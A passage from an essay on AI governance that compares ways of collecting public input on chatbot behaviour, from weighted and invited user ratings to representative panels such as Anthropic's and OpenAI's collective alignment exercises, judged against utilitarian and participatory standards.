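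For a utilitarian, reweighting is still an improvement if its assumptions are sound, but a defender of participation has more reason to object. In the example with two topics, each rating of a factual answer counts six times as much as each rating of a personal one. Two people may rate with equal care, yet one has a sixth of the other's influence because too many people rated the same kind of conversation. This resembles giving educated citizens extra votes, except that the extra weight goes to scarce ratings.

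Unequal weights could protect groups that rarely rate by making the totals match the population, but they do not make the raters representatives of those groups. Coyne allows that a company might weight annotators by group to protect a minority, whether it treats the annotators' judgements as evidence or as authority. If 10 of 100 raters are over 60, while half of all users are, the company would have to count each of those ten nine times as much as a younger rater. The ten would then be speaking for every older user who did not rate, even though they are volunteers, not a random selection of older users, and may not know that the company is using them in this way.

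### Asking at random and asking everyone

A company could instead pick chatbot answers at random and invite the users who received them to rate them. This removes the advantage of people who rate often, because the company chooses whom to ask. People who use the chatbot equally often also have the same chance of being invited, which brings the process closer to a lottery.

People can still ignore the invitation. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 25% of them reply, compared with 50% of dissatisfied users. Then 67% of replies would be positive, the same error as in a voluntary system where dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate. But the company knows who did not answer the invitation, so it can send reminders or offer payment. If that raised the response rates to 85% for satisfied users and 95% for dissatisfied ones, 78% of replies would be positive. With ordinary rating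 buttons, the company has no definite list of people to follow up.

A utilitarian would prefer the invited ratings as evidence, and could ask the same people how much the answer mattered to them. On the participatory standard, invitations are fair to users who would not have noticed the buttons, but they take influence away from someone who wants to object and happens not to be invited. The company could keep the buttons for reporting faults and use only the invited ratings to estimate what users think. It would still be asking people about their own conversations, so almost everyone it asked about a refused request for an address would have wanted the address.

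Requiring users to rate answers would end self-selection among those who kept using the chatbot, but it would also produce careless ratings. If 80% of users are satisfied and 30% of all users press one of two buttons at random just to continue, 71% of the ratings will be positive. Some people would leave instead, and the remaining users would again be a self-selected group. Requiring a rating for every answer would also waste users' time, about 280,000 hours a day for a billion daily answers at one second each. A company could avoid most of that lost time by requiring a rating for only one answer in a thousand, which would amount to a random survey that people could not refuse.

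Requiring users to rate is even harder to defend as a way of giving them a voice. It would take away their freedom to withhold judgement. Under policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it could also stop them from keeping a conversation out of training, unless the company separated rating from permission to train. Even then, required rating would not give a voice to people outside the conversation or stop users from approving of flattery.

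### Representative panels

A panel can include people who have never used the chatbot, and it can consider a rule instead of a single answer. Anthropic tried something like this in 2023, when it gathered principles from a roughly representative sample of 1,000 American adults for a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model applies when judging answers in training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) presented the exercise as a response to a growing consensus that developers alone should not decide how language models behave.

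Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and used them to train a research model. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it later used one of the clauses to train a released model. They think the exercise only informed the company, because Anthropic had not committed beforehand to any procedure for accepting or rejecting the results. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes the company's description of it as an account of "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". Anthropic does not claim the public's authority in that description.

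OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec in a more international exercise of about the same size. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

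Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It also acknowledged that requiring people to read English had introduced selection bias, and that a process with many automated parts might not provide enough legitimacy.

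OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final say. Participants judged separate examples, so they might have favoured allowing erotica without considering children's safety, or political content without considering mass persuasion. The same argument also supports giving participants that information and asking them again. Ovadya and colleagues say a panel needs both information and deliberation, among other qualities, before a company gives it more power.

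This exercise came closer than ratings to meeting Coyne's condition on selection because the participants varied in age, education and use of AI, though they were not a random sample of the world or of any country. It did not meet his condition on consent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public input among several influences on the Model Spec and explains that staff from across the company approve the final changes.

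In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and others worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to consult 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents. The lab announced in *People Shaping AI* that this put "everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the participants' role more modestly, as providing "considered feedback", which a company can accept or reject.

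Meta has shown elsewhere that a company can bind itself to outsiders. Its Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions on whether individual posts should stay up, although Ovadya and colleagues point out that Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Anthropic's sample in 2023 was roughly representative but had no power over the company. The only obstacle to giving a representative group binding power is that the company would have to accept rules it disliked.

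A government could apply some of the pressure instead. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that a randomly selected council of 100 people choose a small set of constitutions, and that federal contracts go only to developers whose models follow one of them. Developers could still refuse, but they would lose the contracts.

Even a binding panel may serve a small group badly. Suppose one person in 200 is hiding from someone dangerous. A random panel of 100 has about a 61% chance of including none of them, and a panel of 1,000 would include about five, whom the others could easily outvote. A utilitarian would want the panel to learn how much those people stood to lose, perhaps by hearing from a charity that works with them, and to estimate the total effect of each rule instead of just counting votes. The company could also reserve extra seats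 for people in hiding. Coyne notes that some think minorities should have influence even when they are too few to get representation. But reserved seats would give people in hiding more than their proportional share of the votes, so a company that claimed authority from equal votes would have to justify the exception to everyone else.
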